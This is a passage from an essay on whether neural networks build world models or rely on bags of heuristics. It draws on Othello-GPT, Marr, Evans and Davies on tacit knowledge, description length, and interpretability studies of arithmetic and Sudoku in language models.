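Researchers have also trained neural networks to predict the next board in Conway's Game of Life. Each part of these networks computes its output from its immediate inputs, but the networks differ greatly in how well they capture Conway's rule.

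According to *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* (2024), a convolutional network with two layers and 23 trainable parameters can represent the Game of Life's update rule exactly. A convolutional network uses the same small set of weights at every position in its input, so it applies the same rule everywhere by design. Such a network is much harder to train than to specify. *It's Hard for Neural Networks To Learn the Game of Life* (2020) used Life as an idealized test of whether networks can learn an update rule that works over many steps, and networks of minimal size rarely learned it. According to *The Geometry of Logic* (2026), a newer convolutional design has since succeeded in all 128 training runs.

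A transformer has to learn from examples that every part of the grid follows the same rule. LifeGPT, a 12-layer transformer, trained on 10,000 random 32-by-32 boards and then predicted the next state perfectly for 109 of 110 new boards. That is impressive for a single step, but if the risk of an error were the same at every step, LifeGPT would have only about a 40% chance of getting through 100 steps without one.

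*The Geometry of Logic* also tested networks trained on far less data: ten pairs of boards, plus shifted, rotated and reflected copies. On new 6 by 6 boards, its own design predicted 88.7% perfectly, compared with 80.5% for an ordinary transformer. On boards where live cells touched less often than in any training example, the scores fell to 79.3% and 69.1%. Results on these sparse boards varied too much between training runs to rank the two designs reliably. A network that had learned Conway's rule exactly would have scored 100% on both sets. These networks had evidently learned something that depended partly on which boards they had seen, and we couldn't have discovered that from knowing that they were made of simple parts.

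### Do rules and models compete as descriptions?

A defender of the argument might accept all this and still insist that the rules are really there, while the "model" is only our summary. The neuroscientist David Marr (1982) gave reasons not to rank the rules above the model in this way. He thought that fully understanding a machine that processes information requires understanding it at three levels, which he illustrated with a supermarket cash register.

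The most abstract level concerns what the cash register computes and why. It adds, because addition is the only operation that fits our ideas about shopping. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods shouldn't affect the total, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and a refund should cancel a purchase. The next level concerns how the register represents numbers and what algorithm it uses. It might use ordinary digits and carry whenever a column adds up to more than nine. The last level concerns the physical device. A child with a pencil may follow the same algorithm as the register, although the child uses neurons and the register uses wires and transistors.

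Marr thought that these levels constrain one another only loosely and that an explanation at one doesn't replace an explanation at another. He compared researchers who hope to explain perception from neurons alone to someone who examines a bird's feathers to find out how it flies. On this view, a system can consist of simple parts and also have a model, because the first claim describes the device and the second describes what the device represents and how it uses the representation.

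Dennett's most elaborate example supports the same point. In principle, one can build a general-purpose computer on a Life grid out of gliders, eaters and other patterns. It could run a chess program that stores the current position and searches several moves ahead, or one that looks up replies in a table of positions. Every cell would follow Conway's rule in either case, but we would still have good reason to say that only the first program keeps and uses a model of the board.

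Rules and models can still be competing explanations. Marr describes a housefly steering with about five fast, rigid and independent systems. One makes the fly land when its visual field expands quickly enough, heading towards the centre of the expansion, and cuts power to the wings when its feet touch something. Another turns the fly towards small moving objects. This works well when the object is another fly a few inches away, but the fly will sometimes chase a falling leaf or an elephant 100 yards off. Marr thought it extremely unlikely that the fly has any explicit representation of the world around it. Human vision, by contrast, produces descriptions of the shapes of objects, even though human brains are also made of cells that respond to their immediate inputs.

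The argument relies on physical facts that are the same for flies and people, but Marr's conclusions about the two differ. His claim about the fly is at the level of representation and algorithm, where "it goes straight from a few visual triggers to a turn" and "it works out where things are and then decides" are competing explanations. The finding that Othello-GPT has a rule for A4 is also at that level, since the rule is about moves and squares. We need evidence from inside the network to know what such rules form together, and the general argument about physical parts doesn't provide any.

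Describing a network's rules is still useful when it has a world model. Sodium considers just saying that Othello-GPT has a world model and ignoring how it works, but expects models of the real world to be imperfect, so researchers will need to look at the rules to understand the faults. That seems right, and the seven games in which the A4 rule misfired are a small example. However, a list of rules is not enough. Marr complained that AI researchers had long treated a heuristic program for a task as if it were a theory of the task, and often had to run the program to find out whether it would handle a particular case. Sodium guesses that a single run of a large network might involve between a thousand and a million heuristics, and admits that listing them for one input may not reveal what the network would do with another.

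### An unlimited bag

The post's more serious difficulty, which Sodium concedes, is that a large enough bag of heuristics fits any network. For example, researchers disagree about whether the chess network Leela looks several moves ahead or has only learned patterns that span several moves. Sodium is unsure who is right but expects a set of heuristics to account for the network in either case. If so, the hypothesis can't help decide between the two explanations.

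*All of Sodium's Comments + Replies*, a page on the forum LessWrong, includes part of the argument over Sodium's answer, the prediction that humans will be able to understand the heuristics. Jeremy Gillen, the commenter who raised the example of logic gates, doubted that this prediction follows from the hypothesis. Sodium replied that automated tools could do much of the work and that researchers probably wouldn't need to understand very many heuristics at once. That may well be true, but it is a separate prediction about research methods.

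Gillen also suggested turning the idea into a real hypothesis by putting limits on the heuristics. For example, each heuristic might depend on fewer than five others below it and influence fewer than five above it, or its inputs and outputs might carry no more than 30 bits. A network could break limits like these, and Othello-GPT probably breaks the first, because its A4 rule changes the recorded owner of several squares, which many pattern neurons then read. Sodium agreed that limits would make the hypothesis stronger but preferred to wait for more experiments, and granted that the hypothesis didn't yet make many concrete predictions.

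Daniel Tan, another commenter, objected that we can hardly ever tell which heuristic a network is using, because the one we found may always be a special case of a slightly more general one. This is a reasonable worry about any single rule, though experiments can reduce it. For example, the A4 rule doesn't carry over to other parts of the board, which is evidence against at least its most obvious generalization.

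In a third exchange, the two sides may disagree about very little. The commenter Noosphere89 cited an experiment in which GPT-4, an older OpenAI language model, decoded shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. The model was unusually good at shifts of 13 places, which are by far the most common in its training data, as we would expect if it had memorized special rules for them. But it also did better with small shifts than with large ones, as if it were stepping through the alphabet and sometimes making a mistake. Noosphere89 took this as evidence of an algorithm. Sodium answered that the model might have separate heuristics that turn *a* into *b*, *b* into *c* and so on, with a limited ability to chain them, and allowed that such a set might count as an algorithm. A glider also moves because a system applies a small table again and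 again. The experiment looked only at the model's answers, so it can't confirm either account, but the accounts differ mostly in what they call the mechanism.

The claim that a network has a world model can also be too loose to be informative, so Li and colleagues accept only simple functions for decoding a network's activations. They also don't conclude that a program has a model of noughts and crosses just because it predicts every board correctly, since it could be looking up each sequence of moves in a table. The claim that a network is all heuristics needs its own restrictions before it is informative about a particular network.

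### Networks as piecewise linear functions

There is a mathematical result that seems to give the deflationary view exactly what it needs. Many neural networks use a unit called a ReLU, which outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Such a network computes a continuous function made up of flat pieces. As *On the Geometry of Deep Learning* (2024) explains, the network divides the space of possible inputs into tiles with straight edges, called convex polytopes. On each tile ω, the output is just a linear function of the input x plus a constant:

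f(x) = A_ω x + c_ω

According to *Batch Normalization Explained* (2022), the tile boundaries within one layer are the places where some unit in that layer switches on or off. This can make the network look like a huge look-up table that finds the right tile and applies the simple rule stored there.

The result is correct, but it holds exactly only for piecewise linear units. Smooth units need a separate, probabilistic argument. A transformer as a whole also isn't piecewise linear, because its attention layers multiply activations together.

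More importantly, the result holds for every ReLU network, whether it has learned a uniform rule, memorized its training data or not been trained at all. Conway's rule itself is easy to compute this way. Let s be 1 if a cell is on and 0 if it is off, let n be the number of its neighbours that are on, and let t = s + 2n. The cell should be on at the next tick only when t is 5, 6 or 7. If R stands for a ReLU, four of them are enough:

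next state = R(t − 4) − R(t − 5) − R(t − 7) + R(t − 8)

As t increases, the output stays at 0 until t = 4, rises to 1 at t = 5, stays there until t = 7, falls back to 0 at t = 8 and remains at 0. The function for one cell therefore has five straight pieces. On a board of 32 by 32 cells, the pieces for different cells combine into an enormous number of tiles, each with its own linear function. The network produces all these functions from the same four units, repeated at every cell, instead of storing each function separately. Changing one weight in this shared rule would change the functions on an enormous number of tiles.

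## Do shared state variables separate a model from a list of rules?

Changing a shared rule affects every case it covers, but changing one entry in a list leaves the other entries as they were. Philosophers of language have used this kind of difference since the 1980s to decide whether a speaker follows general rules or only behaves as if following them.

### Rules that fit and rules that guide

In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, the philosopher Quine (1970) imagined two Danish schools that teach English from different grammar books. One book draws heavily on the Latin grammarians, and the other uses a streamlined system by the linguist Otto Jespersen. In his example, both grammars allow exactly the same sentences, and the boys from the two schools end up sounding alike. Both grammars therefore fit every boy's speech, meaning that they describe it truly. But each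 grammar guides only the half of the boys who learned it, since for Quine a rule guides people only if they know it and can state it. Both grammars also fit the speech of native speakers without guiding it.

Noam Chomsky and his followers proposed something between fitting and guiding, in which native speakers implicitly have one particular grammar in mind, so one of two equivalent grammars can be right and the other wrong. Quine asked what evidence could show this. Suppose one grammar divides the sentence ABC into AB and C, while the other divides it into A and BC. We can't find out which is right by checking whether speakers accept ABC, because both grammars allow it. We also can't ask speakers which parts are real, because we don't yet understand the question ourselves.

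Quine agreed that speakers must have some unconscious habit for building sentences from parts, since they can produce infinitely many. He also allowed that further inquiry might show that one grammar is implicit in speakers' minds and an equivalent one isn't. But that claim would have to be tied to some observable disposition beyond accepting the right sentences, such as a readiness to make certain inferences and not others.

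Suppose two networks always give the same outputs, but one uses a stored board and the other matches whole games to stored answers. Their outputs don't show which network has a model of the board and which has a list of cases.

### A hundred sentences

The philosopher Gareth Evans replied to this kind of doubt in 1981 with a very small language, which *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?* (Wright, 1986) examines in detail. The language has ten names (a, b, c and so on) and ten predicates (F, G, H and so on). Every sentence joins one name to one predicate, so there are 100 possible sentences. If *a* refers to John and *F* means "is bald", then *Fa* means that John is bald.

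One theory of this language has a separate axiom for the meaning of each of the 100 sentences. A compositional theory needs only 21 axioms: ten for the names, ten for the predicates, and one under which a sentence is true if the predicate applies to whatever the name refers to. The two theories assign the same meaning to every sentence, so we can't choose between them by asking speakers what the sentences mean.

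Evans suggested reading the theories as claims about causes inside the speaker. The list implies 100 separate internal states, one for each sentence, while the compositional theory implies 20, one for each word. In the compositional theory, the speaker uses two states to understand a sentence, and each of the 20 states is used in understanding ten sentences.

These claims lead to different predictions about learning. Someone who has a state for each word and has learned *Fa*, *Fb* and *Ga* should be able to understand *Gb* without having heard it before. Someone who relies on a list would have to learn *Gb* separately.

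They also lead to different predictions about the effects of injury. If an injury destroys the state for *a*, the speaker should lose all ten sentences that contain it. If it destroys the states for both *a* and *F*, the speaker should lose 19 sentences, since *Fa* is in both sets of ten. Damage to one entry in a list would remove only one sentence.

Evans thought that a good enough account of the brain would be decisive. Wright replied that we would have to rely on evidence about learning and loss to choose between accounts of the brain. He agreed that this evidence would be highly significant but doubted that it supported the compositional theory. Someone could keep the list of 100 meanings and add a purely causal claim, for example that a single brain state is involved in understanding every sentence containing *a*. They could then explain the pattern of learning and loss without claiming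 that the state has anything to do with John.

Anyone who makes this objection concedes a good deal in the dispute about networks, because a list with that addition includes a shared cause and so is no longer a list of independent rules. Wright's challenge is to explain why we should describe that shared cause as representing something. An answer has to connect the internal state to the world as well as to the outputs.

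Wright also noticed that Evans mentions 20 states although the theory has 21 axioms. The axiom about combining names and predicates has no separate state, because anyone with the other 20 states, as Evans defines them, already combines words correctly.

### Revision, and a list that breaks like a theory

Martin Davies developed Evans's approach in a 1987 paper subtitled "Can a Five per cent Difference Matter?" The difference is between the theory with 21 axioms and one with 20. The smaller theory has no general axiom about combining words. Instead, each predicate's axiom states how to combine that predicate with any name.

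According to *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020), a blog post about this debate, Davies proposed distinguishing these two theories by looking at how speakers revise what they know. Suppose speakers start putting a name next to a predicate to deny that the predicate applies, so that *Fa* now means that John isn't bald. Someone with one general rule for combining words could change the meaning of all 100 sentences by changing that rule, while someone with ten sets of instructions would have to change all ten.

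Davies also required evidence from revision, because evidence from breakdown can be misleading. He described a speaker who stores a memorized list of the 100 meanings in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells. The cells depend on two types of nutrient, and when the supply fails, the speaker loses a whole row or column. The speaker can then lose every sentence containing *a*, as if a state for *a* had been destroyed. But the nutrients have nothing to do with what the cells store. If the speaker finds out that *a* refers to Peter and not John, improving the nutrient supply won't help, and the speaker has to correct all ten entries.

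According to the blog post, this probably doesn't solve the problem, because someone might invent a similar story about revision. In one such story, a clerk looks after the grid and, whenever one entry in a row changes, corrects the other nine to match. Revision would then spread along the row, even though the speaker still looked up each sentence separately. To detect this, we would have to change one cell directly and test the speaker before the clerk could react.

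Researchers can do something close to this with a neural network by changing the activations between one layer and the next. The network does no learning between that change and its output.

A state variable that a network uses should therefore act as a common cause. Editing it should change all the outputs that depend on it, in the way the new value requires, and leave unrelated outputs the same. The last two conditions matter because almost any network has parts that every output needs, and disrupting one of those parts could change all the outputs even if it didn't represent the state variable.

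### Moving the Eiffel Tower

In a later paper, Davies applied these ideas to neural networks. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, explains that Davies's main requirement was a "causal common factor", a component that produces all the outputs belonging to one pattern. Davies thought that networks with distributed representations would lack one. In such a network, the activations for "coffee" differ slightly between "drinking coffee" and "a cup of coffee", so the two inputs may share nothing that reliably sends them through the same mechanism. Budding replies that the activations needn't be identical. Language models represent similar inputs in similar ways, and this may be enough to send them through the same mechanism.

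Budding's main evidence comes from 2022 experiments by Kevin Meng and colleagues on GPT-J, an early large language model. They disturbed the model's activations until it stopped completing sentences such as "The Eiffel Tower is located in" correctly. They then restored the activations bit by bit to see which ones brought back the right answer. Multi-layer perceptrons in the middle of the network seemed especially important.

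Next, they edited the weights of one of these layers so that the pattern for a landmark retrieved a different city. After an edit that moved the Eiffel Tower to Berlin, the model also gave the new location for reworded prompts, and it described walking past the Brandenburg Gate on the way to the tower. Other facts mostly stayed the same. If the model had memorized each sentence separately, changing one should not have affected the others.

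But the edits did not carry over to every rewording, and they sometimes altered unrelated facts. In 2023, Peter Hase and colleagues found that edits at other layers worked about as well as edits at the layers Meng's method had identified. The network may store facts redundantly across several layers, in which case the method finds only part of the common cause. An edit may also override the original fact from somewhere else in the network. That would show that the inserted fact acts as a common cause, but not that the original one did.

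Even a perfect result on the common-cause test would be compatible with a fairly simple list. Such a list could have one entry for each landmark. Changing the Eiffel Tower's entry would change the answer to every question about where the tower is, however the question was worded. The Louvre's entry would correctly stay the same, but nothing in the list would represent how far apart the two buildings are. The test can therefore distinguish a list of facts from a list of sentences, but passing it doesn't show that the facts form a map.

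The variety of outputs also matters. Evans compared a rat that simply avoids a poisonous food with a person who believes that the food is poisonous. The person might also warn their family, take tiny doses to build up resistance, or give some to an enemy. Evans thought that a speaker's tacit knowledge of word meanings was more like the rat's state, because it is used only in speaking and understanding the language. Othello-GPT's board representation is similarly limited. Many neurons read it, but as far as we know they all use it only to help predict legal moves.

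### A world, a network and a model

The common-cause test concerns how an internal state affects the outputs. It doesn't explain what makes the state a model of anything, which was the gap Wright pointed to. The definition by Li and colleagues, illustrated earlier by the robot vacuum cleaner, starts with the relation between the state and the world.

A diagram shows how its parts fit together. In the vacuum cleaner's case, W is the real room, X the camera image, Z the network's activations, Y the motor commands, and M the position on the floor plan:

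```
          f₁           f₂
     X -------> Z -------> Y
     ^          |
   α |          | g
     |          v
     W -------> M
          φ
```

Two routes lead from W to M, one directly through φ and one through the network. The activations contain a world model if both routes always give the same result, that is, if the diagram commutes.

Both φ and g must be simple, and Li and colleagues require each to come from a set of functions chosen in advance. For g, the set might contain only linear functions, or only functions of a single neuron. W often can't be described mathematically, so for φ they suggest functions that people can understand, such as a human labeller's judgement of whether a review is favourable.

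### A coin and two questions

A small example shows how the conditions work. A coin starts heads up. Each of two people then turns it over or leaves it alone, and someone asks either "Is it tails?" or "Is it heads?" The network receives x₁ and x₂, which are 1 if the corresponding person turned the coin over and 0 if they didn't, and q, which is 0 for the tails question and 1 for the heads question. It should output 1 for yes and 0 for no.

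Writing R for a ReLU, as before, we can build the network by hand. Its activations are

z₁ = R(x₁ + x₂), z₂ = R(x₁ + x₂ − 1), z₃ = q

The model M consists of two numbers: the face of the coin, m, which is 1 for tails and 0 for heads, and the question q. A linear function g recovers both, since m = z₁ − 2z₂ and q = z₃. The last step computes the answer:

y = R(m + q) − 2R(m + q − 1)

| x₁ | x₂ | z₁ | z₂ | m | "Is it tails?" | "Is it heads?" |
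|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The value of m is always what we would see by looking at the coin, so the diagram commutes. The other conditions rule out uninteresting ways of making it commute.

M counts as **learned** only if no linear function can recover it directly from the input. To match the second and third rows, a linear function for the face would have to add 1 for each person who turned the coin, so it would give 2 in the last row, where the right value is 0. The network passes, although "learned" is a slightly odd word because nobody trained it.

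The **emergence** condition requires that no simple function can recover M from the output. The answer "no" can mean that the coin shows heads and the question was about tails, or the reverse. The output alone doesn't reveal the face, so the network meets this condition too.

A model is causally complete if some function ψ from M to Y gives the network's output, so that ψ(g(z)) = f₂(z). Here the face and the question determine the answer, so the condition holds. When a model determines only part of the output, Li and colleagues use a function h to extract a simplified aspect of the output, A, which must vary. The condition becomes ψ(g(z)) = h(f₂(z)). For the network trained on Amazon reviews, A is the sentiment of the text it generates.

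The model may be **local**, working only in some part W′ of the world. If the coin starts tails up, or a third person turns it over unseen, m is wrong. In a 2021 experiment that Li and colleagues mention, Belinda Li, Maxwell Nye and Jacob Andreas gave a language model descriptions of actions in a restricted setting and found internal representations of the resulting situation. They had no evidence that these representations explained any of the model's behaviour on other text. Li and colleagues suspect that local models are the most we can hope to find in general-purpose systems.

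We can do to the coin network what Evans and Davies wanted to do to speakers. Suppose the first person turned the coin and the second didn't, so z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0 and the coin shows tails. If we raise z₂ to 0.5, m becomes 0. The network then outputs "no" for the question about tails and "yes" for the question about heads. This one edit changes both answers correctly, although no sequence of turns could have produced those activations.

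### A list that passes

A list of rules can meet the same conditions. A second network could have eight detectors, one for each combination of x₁, x₂ and q, with each detector outputting a stored answer. For any input, exactly one detector is on. A linear function can read the face of the coin by adding up the four detectors for cases where the coin shows tails, and another sum gives the question. The diagram therefore commutes, and the model counts as learned and emergent for the same reasons as before. It is even causally complete for the eight real inputs, because the right answer depends only on the face and the question.

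Li and colleagues' test with a random function can exclude this list. If we replaced the eight detectors with eight random numbers for each input, a linear function could almost always still recover the face, because eight numbers for each of eight cases are enough to fit any labels. The probe's success on the list is therefore uninformative. If we did the same to the hand-built network, which has only three activations, a linear function would almost always fail to recover the face.

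Interventions also show that the list's answers don't depend on a shared state variable. Suppose again that only the first person turned the coin. If we change the list's stored answer about tails from "yes" to "no", its answer about heads remains "no", so the two answers together imply that the coin shows neither face.

Editing the activations tests the causal condition more directly. If we switch on the detectors for x₁ = 0, x₂ = 0, q = 1 and for x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, q = 0 at the same time, the linear function gives m = 1 and q = 1. The answer should then be 0, but the list adds its two stored answers and outputs 2. Li and colleagues recommend testing the causal condition on activations that no real input produces. The example suggests that such tests are essential, since a list of correct answers can otherwise meet the condition.

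The hand-built network also treats different histories as the same when they lead to the same situation. Its z₁ and z₂ each have the same value whether the first or the second person turned the coin. In the list, those histories activate different detectors, and only the probe groups them together. A state variable is shared when many histories set it to the same value and many outputs depend on it. Evans's breakdown test checks the second condition.

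Real interventions are harder to interpret. In a transformer, the natural choice for Z is the activations of all tokens at one layer. The Othello interventions changed only the latest token's activations, and they worked better when repeated at several layers. Li and colleagues suggest that without this repetition, information about the original board could carry over from earlier tokens. So if an edit changes only some of the relevant outputs, it may have missed some copies of a shared state, and the result doesn't prove that the network relies on separate rules.

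### What the definition leaves open

Whether the coin network has a learned world model depends on what we count as simple. If g may read only one neuron, as in the study of Amazon reviews, the network has no model of the coin's face, since neither z₁ nor z₂ equals m. If g may be any linear function, the network has a learned model. If g may be a small neural network, the model no longer counts as learned, because two ReLUs can compute the face from the raw input. Linear functions are a reasonable choice for many purposes, partly because later layers can easily compute them, but the definition doesn't require them.

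The restriction on φ raises a similar problem. Li and colleagues admit that "human-interpretable" is vague. A network might use a state variable that nobody has a word for, and researchers would then find no model until they thought of the right description. This nearly happened with Othello-GPT's "mine" and "yours". In discussing tacit knowledge, Budding similarly argues that our ability to say what an internal structure means depends partly on our concepts, and that specialists may be able to describe structures that everyday language can't.

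The definition covers only the current state, so the coin network satisfies it without any component that predicts the effect of turning the coin again.

Finally, the definition doesn't restrict how f₁ produces the state. Suppose each of ten people may turn the coin, which gives 1,024 possible histories, 512 of which end with tails on top. One network could apply the same update rule ten times, starting with heads and changing the face whenever the next person turned the coin. Another could use a list of 512 detectors, each of which recognizes one complete history ending in tails and sets the same number, m, to 1. Both would arrive at the same m, and their later layers could be identical, so both networks satisfy every condition if we look only at m and what follows it.

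Shared state variables therefore separate a model from a list that goes straight from inputs to outputs, but the state itself may still come from a list. We can check by applying the common-cause test again to the rules that produce the state. If we changed the single step in the first network so that turning the coin had no effect, the result would change for all 512 histories that end in tails. Removing one detector from the second network would change the result for only one history.

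Davies's theories with 21 and 20 axioms differ in the same way. Speakers agree about every word, but in the 21-axiom theory they have one general rule for combining words, and in the 20-axiom theory they have ten separate versions of it. In Othello-GPT, the neuron for A4 looks like one of many separate versions, since changing it should affect only a few squares after one particular move. Editing Maar's circuit for carrying old colours forward should affect squares all over the board if the circuit is as general as it seems.

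## Must a model be shorter than the list of cases it covers?

A theory that reuses its parts is usually shorter, because we need to state each part only once, however many cases it helps with. For example, one general rule for combining words can replace ten separate ones. Several of the definitions that Mitchell collected also require a world model to be compressed. Compression has the advantage of being measurable, at least in simple cases.

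### Bits for the rule and bits for its exceptions

The description length of something is the number of symbols or bits it takes to state it in a given language. *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Grünwald, 2004) compares sequences of 10,000 bits. A one-line program can print a sequence that repeats 0001 throughout. If the sequence records the tosses of a fair coin, the shortest program that prints it will almost certainly be about as long as the sequence. Any regularity in data makes a shorter description possible, and the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen developed from 1978 onwards, treats learning as a search for shorter descriptions.

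Most regularities have exceptions. The simplest version of the principle therefore uses a two-part code, in which the cost of describing data D with the help of a hypothesis H is

L(H) + L(D | H)

L(H) is the number of bits needed to state the rule, and L(D | H) is the number needed to state the data given the rule, which mostly means correcting the rule's errors. Suppose a table records how long various objects took to fall from known heights. We can state the equation that follows from Newton's law and then how far each measured time departs from it. If a rule gives probabilities, stating an outcome with probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so an outcome with probability one half takes one bit and a certain outcome takes none. A complicated curve through every data point leaves no errors but takes many bits to state, while a straight line takes few bits but may leave large errors. The total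 is usually lowest for a rule somewhere between the two.

### A hundred sums and a procedure

There are 100 ways to add two single digits, from 0 + 0 to 9 + 9. If we list them in a fixed order, we need to write only the answers, with two digits each, which takes 200 symbols. The usual procedure for longer numbers needs this list and some instructions:

*Go from right to left. Look up the two digits' sum. If a carry is waiting, count up one. Write the last digit. Carry the first. At the end, write the carry.*

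The instructions add about 160 characters, for a total of about 360. A complete list of answers for n-digit numbers needs 10²ⁿ entries of n + 1 digits each.

| Digits in each number | Sums to list | Symbols in the full list | Symbols in list of 100 plus instructions |
|--|--|--|--|
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 360 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 30,000 | 360 |
| 3 | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 | 360 |
| 10 | 10²⁰ | 1.1 × 10²¹ | 360 |

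For single digits, the list is shorter than the procedure. From two digits on, the procedure is far shorter, because it uses the same 100 entries in every column. The entry for 7 + 8 is used in 199 of the 10,000 sums of two-digit numbers (counting 7 as 07). If someone misprints its answer as 16, all 199 come out wrong. Correcting the entry means changing one digit, while listing the 199 corrections separately would take 1,393 symbols (four digits for each pair of numbers and three for the answer).

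The second part of the code prevents us from making the rule too short. If we shorten the rule by never carrying from the units to the tens, the result is wrong whenever the units add up to ten or more, which happens in 45% of cases. Listing the 4,500 exceptions would take 31,500 symbols, more than the complete list.

### Systematicity

Philosophers have also treated reuse as a requirement on thought. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn argued that thinking is systematic, meaning that anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. We would expect this if both thoughts are made of the same parts, arranged differently. A network of simple connected units can have one ability without the other, depending on its connections, so they concluded that describing the mind as such a network doesn't explain why people always seem to have both.

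Gareth Evans had proposed a similar condition in 1982, the Generality Constraint. If someone can think that *a* is F, they must also be able to think that *a* is G, for any property G they have a conception of, and that *b* is F, for any other thing *b* they can think about. Speakers of Evans's hundred-sentence language would meet an equivalent condition if they had one internal state for each word. Evans was saying what it takes to have a concept at all, whereas Fodor and Pylyshyn were describing a fact about minds that theories should explain. By either standard, someone isn't adding if they can answer 37 + 48 but not 38 + 47 because they memorized only the first.

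Defenders of connectionism, which Fodor and Pylyshyn had criticized, replied that systematic behaviour comes in degrees. In 1994, for example, Robert Hadley distinguished networks that can handle new sentences only if every word has already appeared in every position from networks that can also handle a word in a position where it never appeared in training. People aren't perfectly systematic either. Most readers understand "the rat the cat chased escaped" but get lost when the same construction is nested once more, as in "the rat the cat the dog bit chased escaped". If systematicity comes in degrees, we can ask which parts a network reuses, and over what range of cases, instead of whether it passes or fails.

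### Arithmetic in language models

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024), Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues looked for the parts of language models used in arithmetic. They gave Llama3-8B, an open model from Meta, and three other models prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They then replaced activations from one problem with those from another to see which components affected the answer. In the middle and late layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were needed to reproduce most of the model's performance.

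Many of these neurons responded to simple patterns. One was active in subtractions with results between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of those results. Others responded to even numbers, remainders after division or patterns of digits. The researchers could match 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to at least one such pattern. When they switched off all the neurons matched to one pattern, accuracy, which had been 95%, fell by an average of 29 points on problems that fitted the pattern and by less on others. They concluded that the models used a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or a memorized list of sums.

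Even a bag like this can be much shorter than the list. Suppose 100 detectors each recognize a block of ten results, such as 150 to 159, and ten others each recognize a last digit. If every detector supports all the numbers that fit, the right answer gets support from two detectors and every other number from at most one. These 110 detectors could distinguish 1,000 results, and each last-digit detector would help with 100 of them. Real neurons are less tidy. When Llama3-8B made mistakes, for instance, it had enough relevant neurons, but on average they gave the right answer slightly less support than when it was right.

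Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, combines an estimate with a last digit in a similar way. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes how it adds 36 and 59. One pathway estimates that the answer is near 92, and another uses the digits 6 and 9 to determine that it ends in 5. Only 95 fits both. The second pathway relies on a fact from our list of 100 sums, and the same fact would help with 76 + 19.

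Nikankin and colleagues' account does not explain how a neuron can recognize that a sum ends in 5. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, proposed an answer after studying two of the same models and a close relative of Llama3-8B. They found that the models represent each number partly as positions on several circles. On a circle with ten positions, each step is 36 degrees, so 8 is at 288 degrees and 7 is at 252. Adding the angles gives 540 degrees, or one and a half turns, which ends at 5, the last digit of 15. Other circles have 2, 5 or 100 positions, and the models also represent the number's size along a straight line. If the models add this way, a neuron that responds to sums ending in 5 may be part of a general procedure. Nikankin and colleagues had regarded earlier evidence of periodic features as a partial view of a more complex mechanism.

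### What later work found

The best evidence of reuse comes from Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Arithmetic in the Wild*. They gave Llama-3.1-8B ordinary addition problems and questions such as "What month is six months after August?" Llama answers the month question by adding 6 and 8 to get 14 and later converting 14 into February, rather than by moving round a circle of twelve months. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from "6 + 8 =" into an unrelated question about months, the model tended to answer "February". Copying in the other direction tended to produce the number 14.

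Feucht and colleagues traced much of the addition to 28 neurons in one layer. Switching them off reduced accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in that layer left accuracy at 86%. Almost all the neurons they identified for months, weekdays and hours were among the same 28. The neurons form groups, each of which computes the sum's position on a circle with 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 positions.

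Each neuron still follows a simple rule, but it is hard to call the 28 a bag if that means rules that don't together form a procedure. The evidence comes from one model and fairly small sums, and the researchers didn't investigate how the model converts 14 into February. That step seems to be a weak point. For offsets of up to one full cycle, the model correctly answered 97% of questions about hours, 92% about weekdays and 82% about months, and most of its errors occurred when the answer went past the end of the cycle. Even on the month questions it got wrong, the copied activations produced the correct sum 63% of the time. So a component can be general even if the system that uses it is only partly systematic.

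Other studies found that models reuse components across formats. In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) gave Llama models the same problems as equations, Python code and stories. Some neurons were important in all three formats. When a model solved a problem in code or as a story but failed on the equation, copying these neurons' activations from the successful run corrected more than 97% of additions and subtractions. The neurons can therefore deliver an answer in several formats, but the copied activations may already contain that answer, so the experiment can't show whether the original failure began in these neurons or earlier. On average, only 30.6% of the shared neurons fell into exactly the same heuristic categories in every format, which suggests that their roles are similar but not always identical.

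*Assign and Add* (2026) describes a smaller model in which attention selects two values and a later circuit adds them. The same circuit does the addition whether the problem contains numbers or variables that stand for them. This is close to what Evans required, since the network can apply an operation it already has to new values.

### Ninety-one copies of one rule

Sudoku offers a different kind of reuse. Players fill a nine-by-nine grid so that every row, column and three-by-three box contains each digit once. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, the May 2026 study of a network trained to solve these puzzles, first looked for a representation of the digit in each cell, but linear probes found it only 80% of the time. Probes for whether a digit was already present in a given row, column or box were perfectly accurate in the middle layers. Together, these 243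 facts determine all 729 facts about whether a digit may go in an empty cell.

The directions that the probes found are further evidence that the network combines these parts. Suppose it represents "3 may go here" as the sum of three perpendicular vectors of equal length, one each for the cell's row, column and box. The sums for two cells should then have a cosine similarity of 1/3 if the cells share one of these parts and 2/3 if they share two, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* reports average similarities of about 0.33 and 0.65, and close to 0 for cells that share none.

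Many attention heads in the middle layers specialize in particular rows, columns or boxes, or in groups of three. They all lower the scores of digits already present in their region and raise the scores of missing ones. When the researchers disabled three of these heads one at a time, the scores of illegal placements rose by between 0.94 and 1.69 points in the disabled head's own region and fell slightly in a comparable region elsewhere.

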